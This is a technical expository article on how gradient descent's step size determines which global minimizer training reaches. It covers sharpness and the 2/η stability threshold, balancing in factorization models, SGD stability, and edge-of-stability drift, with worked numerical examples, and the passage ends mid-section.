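# How Large Step Sizes Shape Which Minimum Gradient Descent Reaches

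## How gradient descent picks one of many global minima

Gradient descent is a method for minimizing a function by taking repeated steps downhill. MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold*, trace it to Cauchy, almost two centuries ago, and in various forms it is now the standard way to train neural networks. Training starts from a loss L(θ), a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits its training data. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each update moves the other way:

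θ → θ − η∇L(θ).

The positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. Small steps make training slow, and steps that are too large make it diverge. When many parameter settings fit the data equally well, the step size can also help determine which of them training reaches.

Most of what follows considers full-batch training, which computes the gradient from all the training data at every step. This introduces no sampling noise, so the starting point and η determine every later iterate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from random subsets of the data, so two runs from the same starting point can differ.

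The natural baseline is gradient flow, the continuous path defined by θ′(t) = −∇L(θ(t)), which gradient descent follows as the step size shrinks to zero. Petersen and Zech's textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes gradient descent as an Euler discretization of this flow, which moves straight in the current downhill direction for a time η and then recomputes the direction. Any effect of the step size on the outcome is a difference between where gradient descent ends and where the flow would have ended.

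### A curve of equally good solutions

A model is overparametrized if it has more parameters than its training data require. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) describes the global minimizers of such models, which are the parameter settings where the loss takes its lowest possible value. For a network with n parameters, d data points, n > d, and a smooth activation function, the settings with zero loss form a smooth surface of dimension n − d, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. The dimension is n − d because each data point imposes one equation on the parameters. This result allows the surface to be empty, but Cooper proves that it is nonempty for a class of sufficiently wide feedforward networks.

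The smallest interesting case has two parameters and one data point:

L(u, v) = ½(uv − y)².

Suppose a tiny linear network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and is trained on a single example with input 1 and target y. The minimizers of its loss form the curve uv = y. For y = 1, the curve contains (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (1000, 0.001), and the network computes the same function at all three points. They differ in the size of the parameters and in the imbalance u² − v², which is 0 at the first point and 99.99 at the second.

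They differ in sharpness too. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it measures how steeply the loss curves upward in the steepest direction. Here the Hessian has diagonal entries v² and u² and off-diagonal entries 2uv − y. On the curve uv = y the off-diagonal entries become uv, and the matrix is then the column vector (v, u) times its own transpose. Such a matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, the squared length of the vector, so

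sharpness at a minimizer = u² + v².

The other eigenvalue, for the direction along the curve, is zero. MacDonald and Vidal give the general version. For a squared-error loss with model f, the Hessian at a zero-loss point is DfᵀDf, where Df is the matrix of first derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. The second derivatives of f drop out because they multiply the fitting error, which is zero there.

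On the curve uv = y, the sharpness ranges from 2|y|, at the balanced points where |u| = |v|, to arbitrarily large values. Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4y² on this curve, the flattest minimizers are also the most balanced and have the smallest norm. In larger models, these three properties need not coincide. Sharpness matters for the choice of step size η because a minimizer repels typical nearby iterates once its sharpness exceeds 2/η. The next section derives this threshold.

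The step size can affect which minimum gradient descent reaches even when it is well below any such limit. Under gradient flow the imbalance never changes, because u² and v² both change at the rate −2(uv − y)uv. With y = 1 and a starting point of (2, 1), the imbalance is 3. The flow keeps u and v positive and ends where u² − v² = 3 meets uv = 1, at about (1.817, 0.550), with sharpness 3.61. Gradient descent with η = 0.4 goes from the same start to (1.6, 0.2), then to (1.654, 0.635), and settles at about (1.644, 0.608), where the imbalance is 2.33 and the sharpness is 3.07. Both endpoints have zero loss, but the one reached with larger steps is flatter and more balanced.

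### Least squares: the start alone decides

This dependence on η is not universal. The standard counterexample is linear regression with fewer examples than parameters, which also has infinitely many minimizers. Gradient descent still has an implicit bias here, meaning a training algorithm's tendency towards particular minimizers when the loss does not distinguish among them, but the step size does not affect this bias.

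In least-squares linear regression, the loss is L(w) = ½‖Aw − b‖², where the rows of the matrix A are the training inputs and the vector b contains the targets. The gradient, Aᵀ(Aw − b), is a weighted sum of the rows of A, so every update adds some combination of the training inputs to w. After any number of steps, the total displacement from the start w₀ therefore lies in the row space of A, the set of all such combinations. If two exact solutions w and w′ were both reachable in this way, their difference would also lie in the row space. It would be perpendicular to every row as well, because A(w − w′) = 0. Only the zero vector satisfies both conditions, so only one solution is reachable from w₀, and any run that converges to zero loss must end there.

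That solution is also the closest one to the start. Any other solution differs from it by a vector perpendicular to the row space, so by Pythagoras it is farther away. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) give this argument in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* and point out that it requires few assumptions. The endpoint stays the same even if the step size changes between iterations or the gradient comes from random subsets of the examples, as long as the loss reaches zero. Momentum doesn't change the endpoint either if gradient descent starts at zero.

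One example from their paper has a single input (1, 2) with target 1. With starting weights (1, 1), the prediction is 3 and the error is 2. Each step of gradient descent on the ½-scaled loss multiplies the error by 1 − 5η, where η is the step size, so training converges for any η between 0 and 0.4. At η = 0.2, the error reaches zero in one step. At η = 0.39, the error changes sign at every step and shrinks by only 5 percent. Both step sizes lead to the same endpoint, (0.6, 0.2). The endpoint does depend on the starting weights. Training from (0, 0) ends at (0.2, 0.4), the solution with the smallest norm.

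*Mathematical theory of deep learning* splits the starting point into a component in the row space and a component perpendicular to it. For small enough constant steps, gradient descent converges to the minimum-norm solution plus the perpendicular component, so training removes the row-space component of the starting point and leaves the perpendicular one unchanged. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) draws the practical consequence that a suitable starting point makes gradient descent converge to the minimum-norm solution, or to any other solution chosen in advance.

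In least squares the Hessian is AᵀA everywhere, so all minimizers have the same sharpness, and for a given step size η either all of them are stable or none are. Along uv = y, by contrast, the sharpness varies, so changing η changes which minimizers are stable. The row-space argument also fails for uv = y, because the gradient (uv − y)(v, u) changes direction as the parameters move.

### Endpoint maps and endpoint distributions

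The endpoint map Φ_η sends each starting point to the point that gradient descent converges to at step size η, and is undefined where gradient descent does not converge. In least squares, Φ_η is the orthogonal projection onto the set of solutions for every η at which gradient descent converges. In the factorization example, Φ_η(2, 1) changes with η.

For gradient flow, Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, define Φ(x) as the limit of the flow that starts at x. If the loss is smooth, the minimizers form a smooth surface, and the Hessian has constant rank along it, then Φ is twice differentiable near the surface, so a slightly different start there gives a slightly different endpoint. For gradient descent with finite steps, arbitrarily small changes in the start can produce very different endpoints when the step size is close to the largest that still converges.

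When the start is random, the endpoint distribution assigns to each set E of minimizers the probability of drawing a start that Φ_η sends into E. If some starts diverge, it makes sense to condition on convergence. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, Liang and Montúfar (2025) call the set of all starts that converge to a given point its basin of attraction. The endpoint distribution gives the share of the starting probability that falls into each collection of basins.

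In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues measure the size of a function's basin by the probability that an optimizer, started from random parameters, finds that function with zero training error. This definition groups together all parameter settings that compute the same function. It therefore treats the whole curve uv = y as a single outcome and cannot show whether the optimizer is more likely to reach flat points on it.

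Claims about implicit bias differ in how much they predict about where gradient descent ends. "Gradient descent reaches the solution closest to the start" is a pointwise implicit bias, a rule that predicts the endpoint (or some property of it) from the individual start. "Typical runs do not end at minimizers sharper than 2/η" is weaker because it rules out some endpoints but gives no way to choose among the rest. A distributional implicit bias is a regularity in the endpoints that a whole distribution of starts produces, and it can hold even where prediction from a single start is hopeless.

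Because gradient descent is deterministic, Φ_η exists, and a computer with exact arithmetic could evaluate it to any precision wherever gradient descent converges. But if tiny changes in the starting point substantially alter the endpoint, no realistic measurement of the starting point is precise enough to predict the endpoint. A deterministic rule can still have predictable statistics. Kong and Tao's *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (2020) gives an example in which gradient descent with a large constant step size, on a particular kind of loss function, never converges, yet its iterates follow the same statistical distribution from any starting point. This example concerns the iterates of a run that keeps moving, so it isn't evidence about endpoints.

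A rule that assigns an endpoint to each starting point, together with the distribution of starting points, determines the distribution of endpoints, which need not be uniform. In the regression example, starting points drawn from a standard normal distribution around zero lead to endpoints that are normally distributed along the line of solutions, centred on (0.2, 0.4). We can't infer the rule from the distribution of endpoints alone, because many different rules can produce the same distribution.

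### Wide is not the same as uniform

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of values around which there is always some positive probability. A distribution with wide support can have almost any shape. For example, if uv = 1 and η = 0.2, the minimizers below the threshold 2/η have sharpness between 2 and 10. If 99 percent of endpoints had sharpness between 2 and 2.1 and the other 1 percent were spread evenly over the full range, the support would be the entire interval from 2 to 10, but a prediction of "below 2.1" would be right more than 99 percent of the time. A theorem that every range of sharpness has positive probability is consistent with this distribution, a uniform one, and anything in between.

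No probability distribution on the full curve uv = y is uniform in length, because the curve is infinitely long. Such a distribution would give the same probability to each of infinitely many pieces of length one, so the total would be either zero or infinite, when it must be one.

The minimizers with sharpness below 2/η form arcs of finite length, on which a uniform distribution can be defined in several ways, depending on which quantity is uniform. We therefore have to choose a reference measure, the distribution on the set of minimizers that counts as even. Suppose the norm √(u² + v²) is uniform. The sharpness s at a minimizer is the square of the norm, so a fixed interval of norms covers a wider range of sharpness at larger norms. The density of s is then proportional to 1/√s, which is more than twice as high at s = 2 as at s = 10. If a histogram of the norm is flat, a histogram of the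 sharpness over the same minimizers slopes downward.

For uv = 1 with sharpness between 2 and 10, the choice makes a visible difference to the share of endpoints in the lower half of the range:

| What is spread evenly | Share of endpoints with sharpness below 6 |
|---|---|
| Sharpness, u² + v² | 50% |
| Size of the imbalance, \|u² − v²\| | 58% |
| Norm, √(u² + v²) | 59% |
| Length along the curve | 68% |
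| Area of a thin low-loss band around the curve | 77% |

The volume hypothesis, a well-known idea, rests on a measure like the one in the last row. The points at which uv is within ε of 1 form a band of thickness roughly 2ε/√(u² + v²), so the band is thicker around flat minimizers. As *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) formulates it, the hypothesis is that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of neighbourhoods in parameter space are the main factor determining the kinds of networks that gradient-based training produces. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tests a version of it by comparing gradient learning with random sampling of the weights. The hypothesis is a distributional claim with volume as its reference measure. Using volume does not give the unbounded curve a finite total measure, because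 the full band also has infinite area.

Another possible baseline for studying the effect of step size is the distribution of endpoints that gradient flow reaches from the same starting points. Any difference from this baseline comes from the finite steps alone, whereas a departure from a distribution uniform by length along the curve could reflect where the starting points were.

Liang and Montúfar prove that simple pointwise biases break down near the largest convergent step size. They leave open the central question of whether a distribution of starting points ever induces a uniform distribution over some subset of the minimizers, or one that concentrates in a predictable way. "Uniform" has a definite meaning only relative to a reference measure, which still needs to be specified. Concentration depends less on this choice, because endpoints that cluster around one minimizer do so whether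 they are plotted by norm or by squared norm.

The evidence on these questions comes from stability theorems, small models and experiments on deep networks. Stability theorems cover broad classes of loss functions and identify minimizers that gradient descent cannot reach from typical starting points at a given step size, but they don't show how often it reaches each of the others. For small models such as ½(uv − y)², there are exact proofs that gradient descent favors balanced solutions at moderate step sizes and that this tendency breaks down at larger ones. Even for these models, researchers mostly have to calculate or simulate the distribution of endpoints for a particular region of starting points. With deep networks, they can train from many starting points and at many step sizes and record the final sharpness, norm and test error, but they have no description of the full set of minimizers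 to compare the results against.

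## Stability theorems: which minima a step size rules out

Near a minimizer θ*, the gradient is approximately H(θ − θ*), where H is the Hessian at θ*. One step of gradient descent therefore multiplies the error θ − θ* by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix. If the error points along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the step only rescales it:

new error ≈ (1 − ηλ) × old error.

The error shrinks when 1 − ηλ lies strictly between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means λ < 2/η. Eigenvalues of zero correspond to directions along the surface of minimizers. Errors in those directions don't change, and the run ends at a neighbouring minimizer. A minimizer is linearly stable if its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, is below 2/η.

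With η = 0.2, the threshold is 10. Along an eigenvector with λ = 8, each step multiplies the error by −0.6, so an initial error of 0.01 becomes −0.006, then 0.0036, and after ten steps about 0.00006. With λ = 12, the multiplier is −1.4, and the same error grows to about 0.29 in ten steps. On the curve uv = 1 from the previous section, the sharpness is 8 at about (2.81, 0.36) and 12 at about (3.45, 0.29). Gradient descent with η = 0.2 can settle at the first point, but near the second its overshoot grows with each step.

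### Exceptional starts

Gradient descent can still end at a minimizer above the threshold. A run that starts exactly on one stays there, because the gradient is zero. A run can also jump onto one. For the loss ½(uv − 1)² and η = 0.2, a single step from a certain point near (4.145, 2.413) lands exactly on the curve of minimizers uv = 1, near (−0.198, −5.048), where the sharpness is 25.5. A run that starts slightly to one side misses the curve, and the next step multiplies the error by about −4.1. With more training examples, the error from some starts also dies out in the unstable directions and the run gradually approaches an unstable minimizer, but these starts have zero volume too.

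Chemnitz and Engel (2024), in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, prove how the step size η limits which minimizers gradient descent can reach. Their theorem concerns neighbourhoods because, on a continuous set of minimizers, a single point usually has probability zero of being the endpoint, whether or not it is stable. If the sharpness at a minimizer is below 2/η, gradient descent from a random start has a positive probability of ending in each neighbourhood of it, however small. If the sharpness is above 2/η, the minimizer has some neighbourhood in which gradient descent ends with probability zero. Countably many such neighbourhoods cover all the minimizers above the threshold, so the probability of ending at any of them is zero. The theorem does not cover sharpness exactly equal to 2/η.

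The proof requires the gradients of the model's outputs on different training examples to be linearly independent at every zero-loss point. The distribution of starting points must give positive probability to exactly the sets with positive volume, as a normal distribution does. Finally, one step of gradient descent must not map a set with positive volume to a set with zero volume. This last condition fails in the least-squares example with input (1, 2) when η = 0.2, because one step sends the whole plane onto the line of solutions. Chemnitz and Engel consider the condition reasonable for common network architectures at almost every step size.

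### From gradient descent to SGD

In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, Wu, Ma and E (2018) used the textbook multiplier 1 − ηλ to study which minima a training algorithm can reach. They trained a network on 1,000 images of clothing with η = 0.1 and reached a minimizer with sharpness 19.7, just under the threshold of 20. When they restarted gradient descent from there with η = 0.3 and η = 0.5, which lower the threshold to 6.7 and 4, the iterates left that minimizer.

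Wu and colleagues also found that SGD has a stricter stability requirement than full-batch gradient descent. In a toy example, the loss is the average of two functions and has minimizers at x = 0 and x = 1, both with sharpness 2. At x = 0 both functions have curvature 2, but at x = 1 their curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8. Full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.7 multiplies the error by −0.4 at each step near either minimizer. SGD picks one function at random for each step, so near x = 1 it multiplies the error by either 0.86 or −1.66. The error tends to grow, and SGD escapes to x = 0. They call the spread of curvature across examples non-uniformity, and their stability condition for SGD limits both non-uniformity and sharpness.

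For SGD, the answer also depends on how "stable" is defined. Suppose each step multiplies the error by 0.5 or −1.5 with equal probability. The expected squared error grows by 25 percent per step, yet the error in a typical run shrinks, because two steps, one of each kind, multiply its size by 0.75. Chemnitz and Engel show that, at almost all minimizers, the typical growth rate determines whether SGD can end there. Earlier work mostly used the expected squared error. Mulayoff and Michaeli derive the exact stability threshold under that definition for the linearized updates in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023), and find that it is very close to the full-batch threshold even at moderate batch sizes.

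### What the linear approximation leaves out

The derivation treats the loss as quadratic near the minimizer. Above the threshold, the error grows and the neglected higher-order terms start to matter. Mulayoff and Stich (2026), in *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD*, illustrate this with two functions of one variable, ½x² + ¼x⁴ and ½x² − ¼x⁴. Both have sharpness 1 at the minimizer x = 0, so the threshold for each is η = 2. Just above it, gradient descent diverges on the first function but settles into a cycle on the second, alternating between two points on either side of the minimizer (x = ±0.30 at η = 2.2).

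The two functions behave differently because of how their curvature changes away from zero. On the first, the curvature rises, so overshooting gets worse as the error grows. On the second, the curvature falls, so overshooting weakens as the error grows, until each step exactly reverses the error. Chen and Bruna (2023) showed that for a general function L of one variable, a stable cycle appears just above the threshold when 3(L‴)²/L″ > L⁗ at the minimizer.

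Mulayoff and Stich find the exact condition in many dimensions. Let v be the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue, and let vᵢ and λᵢ run over all the eigenvectors and eigenvalues. A stable two-point cycle exists if and only if

3 Σᵢ (D³L[v, v, vᵢ])² / λᵢ > D⁴L[v, v, v, v],

where D³L and D⁴L contain the third and fourth derivatives. Chen and Bruna had conjectured that the term with vᵢ = v must exceed the right-hand side by itself. A counterexample is ½x₁² + x₂²/10 + βx₁²x₂ + x₁⁴/10. Along x₁ alone this function resembles the one on which gradient descent diverges, and the conjectured condition fails for every β. But when |β| > 0.2, oscillation in x₁ pushes x₂ to where the curvature along x₁ is lower, and the cycle is stable.

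From a typical start, gradient descent with a constant step size still does not converge to a minimizer whose sharpness is above the threshold. It can stay nearby, though, and it converges if the step size later shrinks enough to raise the threshold above that sharpness. When the step size decreases during training, the final threshold therefore limits where the run can end, and the run can end at a minimizer that was unstable earlier.

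The theorem assumes an isolated minimizer whose Hessian has only positive eigenvalues, with a single largest one. Overparametrized models violate this assumption because their minimizers form surfaces. MacDonald and Vidal analyse gradient descent near the flattest part of such a surface, where the same oscillation also pushes the iterates sideways towards flatter minimizers. The next section covers this effect.

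For SGD, Mulayoff and Stich prove that a single possible batch whose own stability threshold is below the step size can make the expected distance from the minimizer diverge. If SGD picks at random between ½x² + ¼x⁴ and ¼x² at each step, the linear analysis of the expected square gives a threshold of 2.4, but the expected distance diverges for every η above 2. Long streaks of the first function are rare, but the cubic term in its gradient makes the error grow so fast during a streak that those few runs dominate the average. Conversely, a step size below the threshold of every possible batch guarantees stability in expectation if SGD starts close enough to the minimizer.

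### Which functions stable networks can compute

A limit on sharpness can limit which functions gradient descent learns, even though sharpness depends on the parameters and many parameter settings compute the same function. In the two-factor model, every minimizer has sharpness at least 2|y|. If |y| > 1/η, no minimizer is stable, so gradient descent with step size η typically cannot learn a slope as steep as y.

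Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. With a single input variable, such a network computes a function f made of straight pieces that meet at knots. Mulayoff and co-authors had proved in 2021 that a stable solution satisfies

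∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½.

Since f bends only at its knots, the integral is the sum of the absolute slope changes there, each multiplied by a weight g that depends on the training inputs. The limit on this sum is 49.5 for η = 0.02 and 4.5 for η = 0.2, so larger steps allow less bending.

The limit on how much a knot can change the slope depends on where the knot is. If many training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at 0.9. With η = 0.2, a single knot at the centre can change the slope by at most 32, while a knot at 0.9 can change it by about 26,000, so the result puts almost no constraint on the function near the edge of the data.

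Nacson and colleagues extend the bound to several input variables by replacing the second derivative with the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each input variable. They assume a squared-error loss, an exact fit to the training data and no knot that passes through a training point. They also prove that there is a function that stable networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate at any fixed positive step size, although a network with two hidden layers can compute it at a stable minimum. Stable networks with one hidden layer can still approximate sufficiently smooth functions.

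These results bound smoothness but don't give an error rate on new data. They also require an exact fit, which makes them awkward to apply to noisy labels. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao and colleagues (2024) drop that requirement for one input variable. Their smoothness bound has an extra term that grows with the noise and with the error of the fitted function. Under further mild assumptions, they prove that the mean squared error of stable solutions falls as n^(−4/5) with the number n of examples, up to logarithmic factors, so ten times as much data cuts the error about sixfold. This rate is nearly the best possible for the class of functions they consider, but it holds only strictly inside the range of the data.

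With more input variables, the edge of the input region becomes the main problem. Liang, Qiao, Wang and colleagues (*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, 2025) prove upper and lower bounds showing that, for networks with one hidden layer, flat solutions still generalize as the data grow, but the rate necessarily deteriorates exponentially with the input dimension. Their lower bound relies on a phenomenon they call neural shattering, in which hidden units have large weights but are active on very few inputs.

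A network of such units can memorize noise and still meet the stability threshold. Suppose n training inputs lie on the unit sphere and have random labels of +1 or −1. A plane can separate each input from the others, so a network can fit every label by giving each example its own hidden unit. If each unit's weights are scaled to minimize sharpness, the network's sharpness is 1 + 2√2/n. For n = 1,000 that is about 1.003, so the network is at a stable minimum for any step size up to 1.99. A plane can isolate a much larger share of a typical sample in high dimensions than in one dimension, where a single cut point can isolate only the two outermost inputs.

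A small controlled experiment suggests that training can find such solutions. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), rarely active units with large weights emerged and fitted a group of unusual examples.

### From stability to selection

The positive half of the theorem by Chemnitz and Engel holds because runs that start close enough to a stable minimizer end close to it, and a normal distribution over starting points gives every such region some probability. The theorem puts no lower limit on that probability, so the endpoints can still be spread very unevenly. A larger step size that rules out the sharpest minimizers does not necessarily make the average endpoint flatter, because the runs that used to end there might now diverge, and the other runs could also end at different minimizers.

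Stability also cannot explain why gradient flow and gradient descent with η = 0.4 reached different minimizers from (2, 1) in the earlier example. The sharpness at both minimizers is well below the threshold of 2/η = 5, so the theorem rules out neither.

In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the sharpness of the endpoints often varied much less than the threshold allows. On the clothing images, five runs with η = 0.1 ended at an average sharpness of 19.6, against a limit of 20. Runs with η = 0.5 ended at 3.9, so there were flatter minima that would also have been stable at η = 0.1. At η = 0.01 the average was 53.5, far below the limit of 200. Wu and colleagues tentatively suggest that sharp minima vastly outnumber flat ones, at least up to some level of sharpness. Alternatively, sharpness may rise during training until it reaches the threshold, a possibility examined in a later section.

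Larger steps can even favour the sharper of two minima. In *Mind the Drift*, Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) study diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient of a linear predictor is the product of two weights. They separate two effects of finite steps. The Gain depends on the size of the gradients but not their sign, and it can favour flatter solutions with many nonzero coefficients. The Drift builds up while the gradients keep the same sign and largely cancels once they alternate. When the Drift points towards a sparse solution, with few nonzero coefficients, it can outweigh the Gain, and gradient descent with large steps then ends at a sharper, sparser solution.

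## Factorization problems: moderately large steps favour flat, balanced minima

For the two-factor loss ½(uv − y)², a short calculation gives the exact effect of a finite step on the balance between the factors. Write r = uv − y for the residual, the amount by which the model misses its target. One step of gradient descent replaces u with u − ηrv and v with v − ηru. The squares of the new values are

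(u − ηrv)² = u² − 2ηruv + η²r²v²

(v − ηru)² = v² − 2ηruv + η²r²u².

The middle terms are equal, so subtracting the second line from the first leaves

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (u² − v²).

Gradient flow conserves the imbalance because it keeps only the terms of first order in η, which cancel. Gradient descent reduces the imbalance whenever 0 < η|r| < √2.

In the earlier run from (2, 1) with y = 1 and η = 0.4, the first three residuals are 1, −0.68 and 0.05, so the multipliers are 0.84, 0.926 and 0.9996. The imbalance falls from 3 to 2.52 and then to 2.33, where it stays, a total reduction of about 22 percent. With η = 0.04, the imbalance falls by only about half a percent from the same start. For small step sizes, the total reduction is roughly proportional to η, because a step size ten times smaller needs about ten times as many steps and each step removes about a hundredth as much.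 At η = 0.4 the reduction is well above that proportion, because the first step overshoots and leaves a large residual for the second.

At any minimizer the sharpness is √((u² − v²)² + 4y²), which falls as the imbalance shrinks. So if a run converges to zero loss and η|r| stays below 1 throughout, its endpoint is flatter and more balanced than the endpoint of gradient flow from the same start, unless that start is already balanced or already fits the data, in which case the two endpoints coincide.

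When the condition on η|r| fails, a step can make the factors less balanced. Starting from (3.3, −2.6) with y = 1 and η = 0.15, the residual is −9.58, and the first step multiplies the imbalance by −1.06. The imbalance goes from 4.13 to −4.40, so the factor that was smaller in magnitude becomes the larger one, and the balance gets slightly worse.

### Starting near a sharp minimum

Even when gradient descent starts with a small error, it can lose much of the imbalance between the factors if the nearby minimizers are unstable. For example, at (4, 0.3) with y = 1 and η = 0.15, the residual is only 0.2, but the nearby minimizers have sharpness of about 16, above the threshold 2/η ≈ 13.3.

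| Step | Residual r | Imbalance u² − v² | u² + v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 15.91 | 16.09 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 15.70 | 16.09 |
| 8 | 2.09 | 13.36 | 14.72 |
| 9 | −2.22 | 12.05 | 12.30 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 10.72 | 12.04 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 9.65 | 10.17 |
| Limit | 0 | 9.55 | 9.76 |

At first, each step flips the sign of the residual and makes it about 1.4 times as large, while the imbalance hardly changes. Once the residual exceeds 2, a single step removes around a tenth of the imbalance. This lowers the curvature, so the overshoot weakens and gradient descent settles near (3.11, 0.32), with sharpness 9.76. Gradient flow from the same start ends near (4.00, 0.25), with sharpness 16.04. Before settling, gradient descent raises the loss from 0.02 to about 2.5.

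The identity says nothing about whether a run like this converges. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, prove that it does for a wide range of step sizes. They allow u and v to be vectors whose inner product should equal y. From almost every start, gradient descent converges to a global minimizer if

η ≤ min{ 1/(3|y|), 4/(‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 4|y|) },

where u and v are the starting values. For (4, 0.3) and y = 1 the bound is 0.199. For a very unbalanced start near a minimizer, it is almost 4 divided by the initial sharpness, or twice the classical limit. The proof has two phases. While the squared norm ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² is above 2/η, it decreases at every step or every other step, and once it is below 2/η, the run eventually enters a region where it converges steadily.

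The endpoint satisfies ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² ≤ 2/η and, for positive y, ‖u − v‖² ≤ 2/η − 2y. The first inequality is the stability threshold. The theorem adds convergence from nearly all starting points, at step sizes where the loss can rise along the way. The bound on the imbalance tightens as η grows, but this does not prove that every increase in η makes the endpoint more balanced.

In one simulation by Wang and colleagues, u and v each had ten entries and started with norms of 18 and 0.09. With η ≈ 0.0122, the distance ‖u − v‖ fell from 17.9986 to 0.0154, while the theorem guarantees only a distance below about 12.7. I would not treat this nearly perfect balance as typical.

 

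The step size in that run is about 99 percent of the largest that converges. Liang and Montúfar prove that in this range, balancing no longer holds as a rule for individual starts. At step sizes below 2 divided by the initial sharpness, the norms in the simulations barely changed.

Whether a step size is large therefore depends on what it is compared with, and *Flatland* (2026) notes that the literature uses the word "large" inconsistently. For the start (4, 0.3), η = 0.15 is above 2/16, the limit set by the nearby minimizers, but well below 1, the limit set by the flattest minimizer (1, 1).

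A common refinement of gradient flow adds a first-order correction in η, but it does not reproduce strong balancing. Wang and colleagues compared gradient descent with this corrected flow, starting both at (4, 10) with y = 1 and η = 0.026. Gradient descent came close to the most balanced minimizer, while the corrected flow was still unbalanced, near (0.1, 9) in absolute values.

For a general target matrix, Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound on the endpoint, but they have to assume that the run converges. *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization* (2026) goes further by adding correction terms to the imbalance, which gives a quantity that decreases at every step for all step sizes up to a fixed bound.

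### Products of more than two factors

The identity extends to a product of any number of factors w₁, …, w_D. Each step multiplies wᵢ² − wⱼ² by 1 − η²r²P², where P is the product of all the other factors. With two factors there are no others, so P = 1.

Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, express this shrinking in terms of sharpness. They define the gradient flow solution (GFS) sharpness of an iterate as the sharpness of the minimizer that gradient flow would reach from it. In the two-factor model, the GFS sharpness is √((u² − v²)² + 4y²), which fell from 16.04 to 9.76 in the run from (4, 0.3), even while the loss was rising.

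They prove that for products with target 1, the GFS sharpness never increases from one step to the next if the start meets two conditions. First, its GFS sharpness must be at most √2 times the threshold 2/η. Second, there must be a bound B > 1 such that the product of the factors starts between 0 and B, and one gradient step from any point on the same flow path with a product in that range keeps the product in that range. Under these conditions, each step narrows the gaps between the squared factors when they are ordered by size. Gradient flow preserves those gaps, so running it after the step would lead to a more balanced minimizer than running it before. Among minimizers with the same product, a more balanced one is at least as flat.

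How far the sharpness falls depends on the loss when it crosses the threshold. If the GFS sharpness is (2 − δ)/η, with δ at most 0.4, and the loss is at most δ²/200, then the final sharpness is at least (2 − 2δ)/η. For η = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, a run that has reached a GFS sharpness of 9.5 with a loss below 0.00005 must end between 9 and 9.5. With a larger loss, the sharpness can drop much further. Kreisler and colleagues give a four-factor example in which the loss was 5.1 at the crossing and the run ended well below the threshold. They also point out that the sharpness of the two-factor model usually falls below the threshold quickly instead of lingering there. The run that ended at 9.76 when the limit was 13.3 is an example.

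To see whether the pattern extends beyond products, they trained a regression model with squared parameters on 50 random datasets, with two step sizes for each. About 78 percent of the 70,539 recorded changes in GFS sharpness were decreases, and no increase exceeded about 0.1 percent of the threshold. They then tested several neural networks, which the theorem does not cover, on small training sets of 1,000 images or fewer. Every 100 steps, they computed the GFS sharpness by following the flow numerically. It fell towards 2/η while the loss oscillated, with an occasional slight rise early in training.

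Training often starts with large steps and then switches to small ones. After the switch, gradient descent roughly follows gradient flow, so the final sharpness is close to the GFS sharpness at the switch. If the GFS sharpness only falls during the large-step stage, making that stage longer gives a flatter endpoint.

### Oscillation across the valley, drift along it

The imbalance is specific to products, but a similar drift towards flatness occurs near more general surfaces of minimizers. Let p be a point on the surface, λ(p) the sharpness there, and a the displacement from p in the direction of greatest curvature. The loss at the displaced point is about ½λ(p)a². Since λ varies along the surface, the loss also has a gradient along it, ½a²∇λ(p). A gradient step therefore shifts p by about −½ηa²∇λ(p), towards lower sharpness. The shift depends on a², so it has the same direction on both sides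 of the valley and does not cancel when the iterate jumps across.

MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, made this argument exact for models with a single output and one training example. MacDonald and Vidal extend it to any number of outputs and examples, and repair a flawed proof in the earlier paper. In suitable coordinates, gradient descent takes what they call a normal form:

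p → p − ζa²∇λ(p) + smaller terms

a → (1 − ηλ(p))a + a³ + smaller terms.

Here ζ is a positive coefficient. The first line is gradient descent on the sharpness, with a step size that depends on how widely the iterate oscillates. In the second line, 1 − ηλ(p) is close to −1, so a changes sign at each step, and the cubic term limits its growth. Displacements in the other directions across the surface shrink. For ½(uv − y)², the normal form agrees with the imbalance identity where ηλ = 2, since both show the imbalance shrinking by a fraction of about 2ηa² per step.

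Let λ* be the sharpness of the flat minima, the points on the surface where λ is locally smallest. The outcome depends on how η compares with 2/λ*.

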